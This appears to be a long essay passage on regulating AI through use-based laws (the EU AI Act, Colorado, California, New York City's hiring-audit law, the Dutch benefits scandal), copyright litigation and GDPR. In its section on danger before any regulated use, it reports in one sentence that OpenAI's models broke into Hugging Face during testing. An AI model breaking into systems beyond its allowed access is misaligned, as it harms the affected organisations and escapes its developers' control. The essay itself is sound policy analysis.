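A use-based rule starts with a list of purposes, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a benefit. The law divides duties between the developer, who knows how the system works, and the deployer, who knows whom it will affect. It usually also gives the people affected protections such as notice that a system was involved, an explanation of the result, or an appeal to a human.

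### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The best-known argument for such rules comes from the Netherlands, where the state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. The tax agency pays in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the difference later, so honest mistakes are common. In 2013, after news of organised benefit fraud, politicians demanded stricter checks.

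That year the agency began using a model that scored applications by risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. An official checked the new applications with the highest scores, without knowing why they had scored high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that until October 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It called this unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 fined the agency €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

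Most of the damage came after the checks. Officials treated the right to the benefit as all or nothing. If parents could not prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share, the agency could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Over several years, this often added up to tens of thousands of euros. The agency accused many parents of intent or gross negligence and refused them a payment plan. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

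In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected. By 2025 almost 70,000 had applied for redress, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Together they are entitled to at least €1.2 billion, more than 400 times the fine.

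Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities removed 1,115 children of affected parents from their homes between 2015 and 2020. It later compared these families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made removal more likely, so the figure does not measure how many removals the benefits agency caused.

The model was one of several causes. In the case that first exposed the scandal, a fraud team had stopped payments to more than 200 families because they used the same childminding agency. The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined people even if officials had chosen whom to check at random. But the model influenced who suffered, and its use of nationality made foreigners more likely to be suspected.

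### What van der Geest concludes from it

Van der Geest uses the case to attack two assumptions behind compute thresholds: that more compute makes a model more powerful, and that a more powerful model is more dangerous. She compares compute to horsepower, since a lighter, better-engineered car may be faster with a weaker engine. She then argues that the danger depends on the data, the design, the setting and its existing inequalities, so regulators should ask which decisions a system informs, whom it affects and what safeguards exist.

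The Dutch case is strong evidence on the second point because it shows that serious harm does not require much compute. It does not show that compute is irrelevant to other dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon. The horsepower comparison is weaker for the most advanced models, because Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of those models' performance.

Van der Geest would still use compute, but would combine it with tests of a model's abilities and assessments of its effects. Van der Geest would also compare new models with the current best instead of a fixed number, and set stricter rules for sensitive fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance. Heim and Koessler take a similar position.

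### The EU's banned and high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, the most ambitious use-based law so far, bans some uses of AI outright. Companies and public bodies may not use AI to predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, or to infer people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. They may not build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, as Clearview AI did. The Act also bans harmful manipulation, some kinds of social scoring, and most live facial recognition by police in public places.

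In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation, shows that the bans cover apps sold for that purpose and also any system that lacks reasonable safeguards, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work. The developer of such a system breaks the law.

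The Act allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses, subject to conditions. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including benefits, credit and some insurance), law enforcement, migration and asylum, and the courts and elections. A separate group, based on Annex I, covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

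Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must assess and reduce its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them. Someone seriously affected can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Data protection law adds separate rights over automated decisions.

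Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. The deployer has to describe:

- how, how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups the system may affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee the system
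- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

It sends the results to the national regulator. An ordinary private company that buys hiring software has no such duty, although hiring is a high-risk use.

Most of these rules do not apply yet. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the later date for public authorities, which comes from EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). That paper is a critique by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and its allies, including ARTICLE 19.

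| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2, 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement of the bans |
| December 2, 2026 | The bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, 16 months later than planned |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems that public authorities use |

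The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, justified the changes by saying they would give companies greater legal certainty and make Europe more competitive. The EU's diplomatic service published the Council's statement as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. EDRi replies that timely guidance and well-funded regulators would have provided more certainty. It also warns that private companies have a reason to hurry, because those that put a system on the market before December 2, 2027 may avoid the full duties unless they later make substantial changes to it.

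Another weakness, which predates the delay, is that a developer in an Annex III area can decide for itself that its system is not high-risk, for example because the system does only a narrow preparatory task. The Commission proposed to stop listing these decisions in a public database. Legislators kept the listing but removed the developer's reasons and the countries where it sells the system, information an outsider would need to challenge the decision.

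The Dutch model would almost certainly be high-risk under this law, because it helped a public authority decide who was entitled to a benefit. The developer's exemption would not apply, since it excludes systems that profile people. The agency would have to check its data for bias and name the groups at risk before using the model, and parents could demand an explanation. But if a similar model were already running in a European tax office today, the office would have until August 2030 to comply. The Act would also not stop officials from reclaiming a year's benefit over a small missing payment.

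### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first broad American law of this kind, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis said he had "reservations" when he signed it, and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to worries about overregulation, the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws, and the EU's own delay.

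Colorado's new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The state dropped the requirement for impact assessments and adopted what Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes as a narrower approach based on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

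Colorado's replacement for its AI Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general must write rules on the law's disclosures by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

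Colorado has therefore moved most of the protection from before a decision to after it. This saves companies much work on systems that never hurt anyone. But a rejected tenant sees only one decision and cannot tell from it whether the landlord's software rejects one ethnic group twice as often as another. An impact assessment can reveal that pattern before the landlord starts using the software.

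### California's rule on automated dismissal

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 947 on September 30, 2026, and it applies from July 1, 2027. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) described the new workplace laws as banning employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone, but the enacted text is narrower (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

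An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result. If the reviewer cannot do so, or finds the result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the result. The employer must tell a dismissed employee in plain language that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision. It must also give the employee a contact for questions and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used.

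The definition covers scores and recommendations from statistical modelling or data analytics as well as from AI, so it includes small systems. The law also applies to public employers. A union contract can waive the law only if the contract protects workers from algorithmic management.

The human check may be weak. The reviewer can use personnel files, work samples or witness interviews, but may also rely only on the data that produced the score. If that data is wrong, for instance because a warehouse scanner missed half a worker's shift, the reviewer could confirm the mistake.

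Employers could also avoid the notice by deciding that the software was only one factor among many. Once a case establishes that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the law requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This protection is valuable, but somebody first has to bring a case, and an employee who gets no notice may never suspect that software was involved.

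CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows how much legislators cut from the bill. Early drafts let workers obtain 12 months of their own data and sue for damages. Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final law, which sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. An employer that unlawfully dismissed 100 people would owe $50,000 in civil penalties if each dismissal counted as one violation, though a court could also award punitive damages.

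Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have required employers to warn workers before using such systems, according to HR Dive. The state's labour federation sponsored SB 947 and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The same day, Newsom signed AB 1883, which restricts workplace surveillance that infers emotions, much as the EU does.

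### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, calls its AI convention the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026.

The convention has no list of high-risk uses. Countries that join must assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and make sure that people whose rights those systems seriously affect can get information and complain. These duties apply to public authorities. For private companies, each country may either apply the convention's duties directly or deal with the risks in some other way. Countries may also exempt activities that protect national security.

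The EU ratified the convention on May 15, 2026. According to the Council of Europe, entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no date of entry into force for the EU after Albania signed in June. Even in force, the convention would work mostly through national laws, so a country whose laws are already as detailed as the AI Act may have little to change.

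### New York City's test

The EU's high-risk rules, Colorado's law and SB 947 have no record yet because none has started to apply. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, and that law's record is the best available evidence on how a rule of this kind works in practice.

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/50, or 0.6.

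The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. That risk gives employers a reason not to publish their ratios.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites for bias audits and applicant notices that a job seeker could find. The students found audits from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

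The 95 percent may not all have broken the law. Some employers presumably used no such tool. Others may have decided that theirs was not covered, since the city's rules apply only if the software's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides a human conclusion. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law, and the title refers to this problem.

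In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the regulator, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, 75 percent of their calls on the subject never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

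The law's design explains much of this poor result. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, the city waits for complaints from applicants who may not know that software rejected them, and fines start at no more than $500. SB 947 has similar weaknesses, apart from its rule on the burden of proof. The EU will have a public register and fines for high-risk violations of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. Neither New York investigation measured whether the law made hiring fairer, which is harder to determine than whether employers posted a document.

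There is better evidence that courts can stop a bad system. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ended the Dutch government's use of SyRI, which combined records from many agencies to flag possible welfare fraud. The court found the law behind it too opaque to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights. But that took a coalition of civil society groups with lawyers and several years to pursue the case, and the public knew SyRI existed.

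### General-purpose models and the list of uses

A list of uses can fall behind the technology. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by intended purpose and had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to add a separate chapter for these models, including the compute threshold. The same chatbot can write a poem or rank job applicants, so its developer cannot say in advance which category it belongs in.

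The Act makes whoever gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose legally responsible as its provider. The original developer must then hand over documentation and give technical access. But under the 2026 text, the developer is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A small recruitment firm that used the system for a high-risk purpose anyway would have to document a model it did not build, without the developer's help.

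Colorado and California handle this better by basing their rules on the decision being made. SB 947 applies to a dismissal whether the score behind it came from a spreadsheet formula or the newest chatbot, and an employer always knows when it is dismissing someone. The new EU bans on sexual images offer another solution by making developers responsible for what ordinary people can foreseeably do with a general-purpose system.

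The bans also show that a list can change quickly. Legislators agreed on them in May 2026 and set them to apply from December 2. But EDRi thinks legislators rushed the bans and used the wrong procedure.

### Small organisations and paperwork

A rule on hiring covers every business that buys a screening tool, whereas a compute threshold covers a few dozen companies at most for now. Few of the businesses buying these tools employ anyone who could examine a model. The EU responded by letting smaller developers use simplified documentation, and in 2026 extended this to companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover under €150 million. EDRi objects that size is a bad proxy for risk, since a company that small can still sell surveillance software. Van der Geest argues that compute is a bad proxy for risk too.

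It makes more sense to put the expensive duties on the developer, who can test a product once for all its customers, and leave the deployer with the duties that depend on local knowledge. The AI Act mostly divides them this way. This division works less well when the developer is a distant AI company that has disclaimed high-risk uses, or when the deployer is a government office that built its own model.

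Even a well-placed duty can become a formality. The 2026 changes let a deployer reuse parts of its data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, and require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire with an automated tool. EDRi accepts that this may avoid duplication, but fears that deployers will copy across an assessment that dealt mainly with data security and treat it as sufficient. A school with excellent data security could still use a model that marks down pupils who write in a second language.

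Human review carries the same risk. At the Dutch tax agency, an official looked at every high-scoring file. Review protects people only if the reviewer knows why the system flagged the case, has time to investigate and can disagree without being penalized. A regulator could check this by asking how often reviewers overturn the system's decisions. Reviewers who never do are probably rubber-stamping them. None of these laws sets a minimum rate, and probably none should, since a quota would encourage reviewers to overturn sound decisions.

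Without paperwork, there is often no information at all. An assessment that nobody reads today may be the evidence that a court or journalist needs in three years to establish whether the agency knew about the risk.

### Danger before any regulated use

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during testing, when no employer or benefits office was using them to make decisions. A law like Colorado's or SB 947 would not have applied, and the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses generally do not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market.

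Supporters of use-based rules could point out that breaking into a computer system is already illegal and that the victim can sue. These laws help after a break-in but do little to make a developer secure its test environment beforehand, and for harm on the scale that SB 1047 addressed, compensation might come too late to matter. Adding "AI research" to the list of high-risk uses would formally cover the gap, but the regulator would still have to identify the few laboratories, among thousands, that could cause such harm, which the EU does with its compute threshold.

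## Copyright as a limit on AI

Copyright can restrain a developer long before anyone uses its model to make a decision. A company that trains on books, songs or news articles has to copy them, and the owner of each work can object without having to show that the model is dangerous, however much compute the company used to train it.

### Where the copying happens

A developer collects works by scraping websites, scanning books or downloading files, sometimes from pirate sites. It makes more copies while it cleans the text and trains the model. The finished model may produce a passage that closely matches one of those works, and a chatbot that searches the web may copy an article to answer a question. A court can judge each act separately, so a company may win on training and still lose on how it got the books.

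Copyright covers the way a work expresses something, not the facts or ideas in it. The copyright often belongs to a publisher, a record company or a society that collects royalties for its members, rather than to the person who created the work.

If a copyright owner wins, a court can award damages, forbid further copying and order the developer to destroy infringing copies. Under American law, an owner who registered the work in time can also claim statutory damages without proving any loss. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the range as $200 to $150,000 per work, and the most common award as $750. Even $750 per work adds up to a very large sum when a developer has copied hundreds of thousands of books.

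### Fair use in the United States

American law permits "fair use" of a protected work without permission. The company that copied the work has to establish this defence, and the court weighs four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose
- the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a factual summary
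- how much of the work the company copied
- the effect on the market for the work

There is no formula for combining them, and judges have reached different conclusions about AI.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that he ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, but that Anthropic violated their rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. Alsup also accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them.

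Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same court, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on much narrower grounds. The 13 authors lost because they had not produced good evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought other authors might well succeed by showing that a model could flood the market with competing works. Readers may buy fewer thrillers by human authors if they can get machine-written ones, even if those copy no sentences. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create competition for authors. The Meta ruling bound only those 13 authors because the case was not a class action.

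The most important American ruling of 2026 concerned a much simpler product, a search engine built by the start-up Ross Intelligence that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a question and four to six passages labelled by how well they answered it. The memo writers based many questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

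On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' copyright win over Ross Intelligence. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used a rival's material for a very similar purpose, advertised against Westlaw and taken some of its customers. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

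Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that Ross's tool only retrieved existing text and that the court stressed the case was not about generative AI. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes the view of the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, that the reasoning will carry over to generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied "merger", the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger matters for headnotes because their editors generally follow the language of the opinion they are summarizing.

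The decision probably helps a novelist less than it helps a newspaper whose readers switch to a chatbot. A chatbot can replace the newspaper directly, but the novelist would have to rely on Chhabria's argument about a flooded market.

Judges also disagree about whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them, because an owner is entitled to a fee for training only if the law already requires permission. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, and Thomson Reuters raised that market again on appeal, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. If lost fees count, almost any unlicensed training causes harm, and each new licensing deal strengthens later owners' claims.

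### The European exception and its opt-out

EU copyright law has a list of specific exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. A 2019 directive added an exception for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large amounts of material for patterns and other information. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material online, the reservation must be machine-readable, such as an instruction to web crawlers. Research organisations, libraries and museums have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of.

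In the EU, developers may train on a work unless its owner opts out. In the United States, a developer learns whether it needed permission only when a court rules, possibly years after training. The European rule is more predictable, but the opt-out gives owners limited protection. A newspaper can post an opt-out on its own website, but not on every site that has copied its articles. Opting out also has no effect on models already trained.

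Two duties in the AI Act are meant to make the opt-out effective. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, and must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission can now enforce both duties, and it uses its lower compute threshold to help decide which providers they apply to.

Legislators wrote the mining exception before chatbots became popular, and copyright owners dispute that it covers training a generative model. Maciej Szpunar (2026) addressed the issue in November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. An advocate general advises the EU's Court of Justice, which is free to disagree. Szpunar's provisional view was that training involves copying, but that the "three-step test", which limits copyright exceptions, gives no reason to read the mining exception differently. He advised the Court not to decide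 the point in that case.

### Whether a model contains copies

Within a week in November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights can themselves be a copy of somebody's work.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy, which Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store Getty's pictures. It did find limited trade mark infringement where early versions of the model had reproduced Getty's watermark. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal the copyright ruling.

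The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The regional court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was copying. It found that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because storing lyrics in a model goes beyond analysing them. It held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

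The two courts had different evidence, since the model in the Munich case recited the works on request, but they also disagreed about the law. If the Munich court is right, a company that puts a model's weights online for anyone to download may be distributing thousands of songs and poems. If the London court is right, a developer can train a model in a country with permissive copyright law and sell it in Britain.

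### Chatbots that look up the news

Szpunar gave his opinion in the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its chatbot, Gemini. Gemini can retrieve articles from the web and use them in its replies to questions about current events. EU law gives press publishers a right over the online use of their publications, separate from the journalists' copyright.

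Two of the Hungarian court's four questions were about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the advocate general would leave them unanswered because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of the articles.

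He was more favourable to publishers on retrieval. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, writes that the company can infringe those rights if its chatbot's answer follows an article so closely that readers can skip the original, or if it scrapes an article from behind a paywall. Anyone can still report the facts in the article.

If the Court agrees, publishers will gain leverage over chatbot answers that they lack over training. A developer trains a model once, perhaps abroad, but its chatbot needs fresh articles every day, and each answer to a European user could be a new infringement.

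That leverage is useful only to a publisher that is able to refuse a deal. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but no competition authority has found that they can. A small news site that depends on Google for its readers may accept whatever terms Google offers.

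### The price of the Anthropic settlement

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion before the trial on piracy, and the court gave final approval on July 20, 2026. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. In total, 482,460 works qualified, and owners had claimed 440,490 of them by April. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the sum per claimed work after legal fees and costs. The other figures are based on the court's order.

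| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Whole fund, per listed work | $3,109 |
| After fees and costs, per claimed work | $3,127 |
| Author's half, where a publisher shares the payment | $1,564 |
| Damages at $750 for every listed work | $362 million |
| Damages at $150,000 for every listed work | $72.4 billion |

The settlement was about four times the usual award and 2 percent of the maximum. When Anthropic agreed to it in September 2025, the company reported revenue at a rate of more than $5 billion a year, so the settlement equaled about three and a half months' revenue. It was 0.8 percent of the $183 billion at which investors valued the company at the time.

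Anthropic has grown much larger since the settlement. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), from a company that sells writing software, reports that the stock market listing made the final instalment due within 30 days. The listing raised 54 times the whole settlement. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, so the settlement is less than a tenth of 1 percent of its value.

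The settlement may still deter piracy, because buying books is so much cheaper. If a printed copy of each of the 7 million pirated books cost $20, Anthropic could have bought them all for $140 million, less than a tenth of what it paid. Scanning them would have added expense and taken time, and a company racing its competitors may decide that saving the time is worth the risk of a lawsuit. But under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys and scans a book owes the author nothing for training on it, so the settlement gives developers a strong reason to change how they obtain books, but not to train on fewer of them.

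Anthropic did not buy a licence through the settlement. The authors gave up claims about past copying for AI inputs, but kept any claims about what Anthropic's models produce and about its conduct from August 25, 2025. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the payment as compensation for training Claude on pirated copies, but Anthropic stated in the settlement that no commercially released model had been trained on any part of the two pirate collections in the case.

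A licence can cost more than the settlement. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book, and would receive the same amount itself, to let an AI company train on the book for three years. An author with a publisher therefore gets less from the settlement than from that deal. A company that compared only those two prices might conclude that piracy was cheaper, especially since the number of listed works is only about 7 percent of the number of pirated copies. Some of those copies were duplicates, but many were of books whose authors had no claim because nobody had registered the books.

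The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, for the week of November 23. According to Writer Beware's update, law firms have appealed over fees and one author has appealed over the terms. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits.

### The case for copyright as oversight

Copyright owners have money at stake and can look for their own work in a dataset or a chatbot's answers, so enforcement doesn't depend on a busy regulator noticing a problem. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, relied on complaints that almost nobody made. In *Bartz*, notices reached owners of 99.5 percent of the listed works, and owners claimed 91 percent of those works, a response the court treated as exceptional.

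Lawsuits can also reveal facts that developers would rather not disclose, because each side in an American case can demand the other's documents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the authors' lawyers had used this process to uncover the full scope of the alleged misconduct, which increased the number of works in the case. A compute threshold would not have revealed the pirated library, because counting the operations used in training does not identify the training data.

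The public learns less from a lawsuit than the lawyers do, and some filings in *Bartz* stayed sealed until January 2026. Statutes can fill part of this gap. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material, and the EU requires summaries for a similar purpose. Safety researchers could also use this information, for example to find out whether a model was trained on laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, but the summaries may be too general to show this.

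### The case against

Courts decide whether a company infringed copyright without considering what its model can do. Ross lost over a search engine that quoted judges and posed no obvious danger. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company could train a model on books it had bought and scanned without infringing copyright, even if the model could break into a power grid. Copyright does not cover scientific facts, so it offers little protection against a model that learns dangerous biology. Szpunar himself wrote that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

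Owners can also sell their permission, and once a developer has paid, the owners have no legal reason to care whether the model is safe. The settlement shows that copyright is far from a safety measure. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but when one author asked the court to have the company's models deleted, the judge replied that this went beyond the settlement. The judge gave the same reply to several authors who wanted other changes, such as credit for sources in Claude's answers.

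Using copyright to withhold text would also do little to slow AI development. At 130,000 tokens each, the listed books contain about 63 billion tokens. That is less than half a percent of the 14.4 trillion in the earlier example of a large training run, though books may be worth more to a developer than the same amount of ordinary web text.

A general duty to pay would have more effect, mostly on small developers. At $3,000 a book, a library of 7 million would cost $21 billion, or 300 times what Heim and Koessler estimated for the chip rental in a run of 10^26 operations. Anthropic could pay that from the money it raised in November, but a university or most start-ups could not. Ross shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of a lawsuit that it lost on appeal more than five years later. Licences bought in bulk might cost much less than $3,000 a book, but a large company could still spread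 the cost over far more customers.

Copyright limits, like compute caps, also face an objection about foreign competition. Ross told the appeals court in March that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross had an obvious interest in saying so, and the argument is weak for a legal search engine. It is stronger for the largest models, because a rule that applies only to training in the United States could push that training abroad, out of American courts' reach, much as Stability's training was out of the British court's reach.

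Copyright protects whoever owns the work, who can be someone quite different from the person harmed. Writer Beware calculates that the publisher Bloomsbury will receive about $21 million from the settlement as its half of the payments on 14,087 titles. Someone whose illness or arrest is described in one of those books, or in a news article that a chatbot retrieves, usually owns none of the text, so copyright gives them no say in how an AI company uses it.

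## Privacy law as a limit on AI

A person whose illness is described in someone else's book may have no copyright claim, but privacy law may still protect them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of the strictest privacy laws, covers any information about an identifiable person, including information that is already public. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU, and to models of any size.

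The GDPR can restrict an AI system at several points. A developer needs a legal ground to collect personal data and train on it. If the finished model reproduces facts about someone, that is a further use of their data. When an organisation uses the model to make a decision about a person, that person may be able to contest the decision.

### The legal ground for training

The GDPR lists six grounds for using personal data. Consent is the best known, but a developer that scrapes billions of web pages cannot ask everyone mentioned on them. Developers often rely instead on "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons for doing so outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

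National regulators coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's regulator requested, explains how they should apply this ground to AI. Suppose a company wants to train a customer-service chatbot on posts from a public forum for people in debt. It would have to pass a three-step test:

1. The company needs a lawful, specific and real interest. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify.
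2. It must need the personal data. If it could build an equally good chatbot without the data, it may not use it.
3. The interests and rights of the people who wrote the posts must not outweigh the company's interest. Regulators consider how private the data is, whether people could reasonably expect this use, and what the company has done to protect them.

The third step is the hardest for this company. People who asked for advice about their debts ten years ago probably did not expect their words to train a chatbot, and a line in the company's privacy policy would not be enough to change that. The company could improve its position by replacing real names with invented ones, skipping websites that object to scraping, and waiting after collecting the data before training on it, so that people have time to opt out.

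Anyone whose data a company uses on this ground can object for reasons specific to their situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. In practice, few people know that their data is in a training set.

The rules are stricter for "special category" data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, which companies may not use without a separate exception. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, this prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies. The EDPB repeats this ruling but does not analyse what it means for AI. Almost any large scrape of the web contains somebody's medical history, so a strict reading would make many training sets unlawful. Regulators have been far less strict than that,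 as their dealings with Meta show.

### Erasing one person from a model

The London and Munich courts disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a song or picture. Privacy regulators face a similar question about personal data. The EDPB says that training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights, and that regulators must examine each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting data about the people in its training set is insignificant, whether someone attacks the model or just asks it questions. The developer must support this with records, such as the results of attempts to extract data. A model trained to imitate a particular person's voice cannot count as anonymous.

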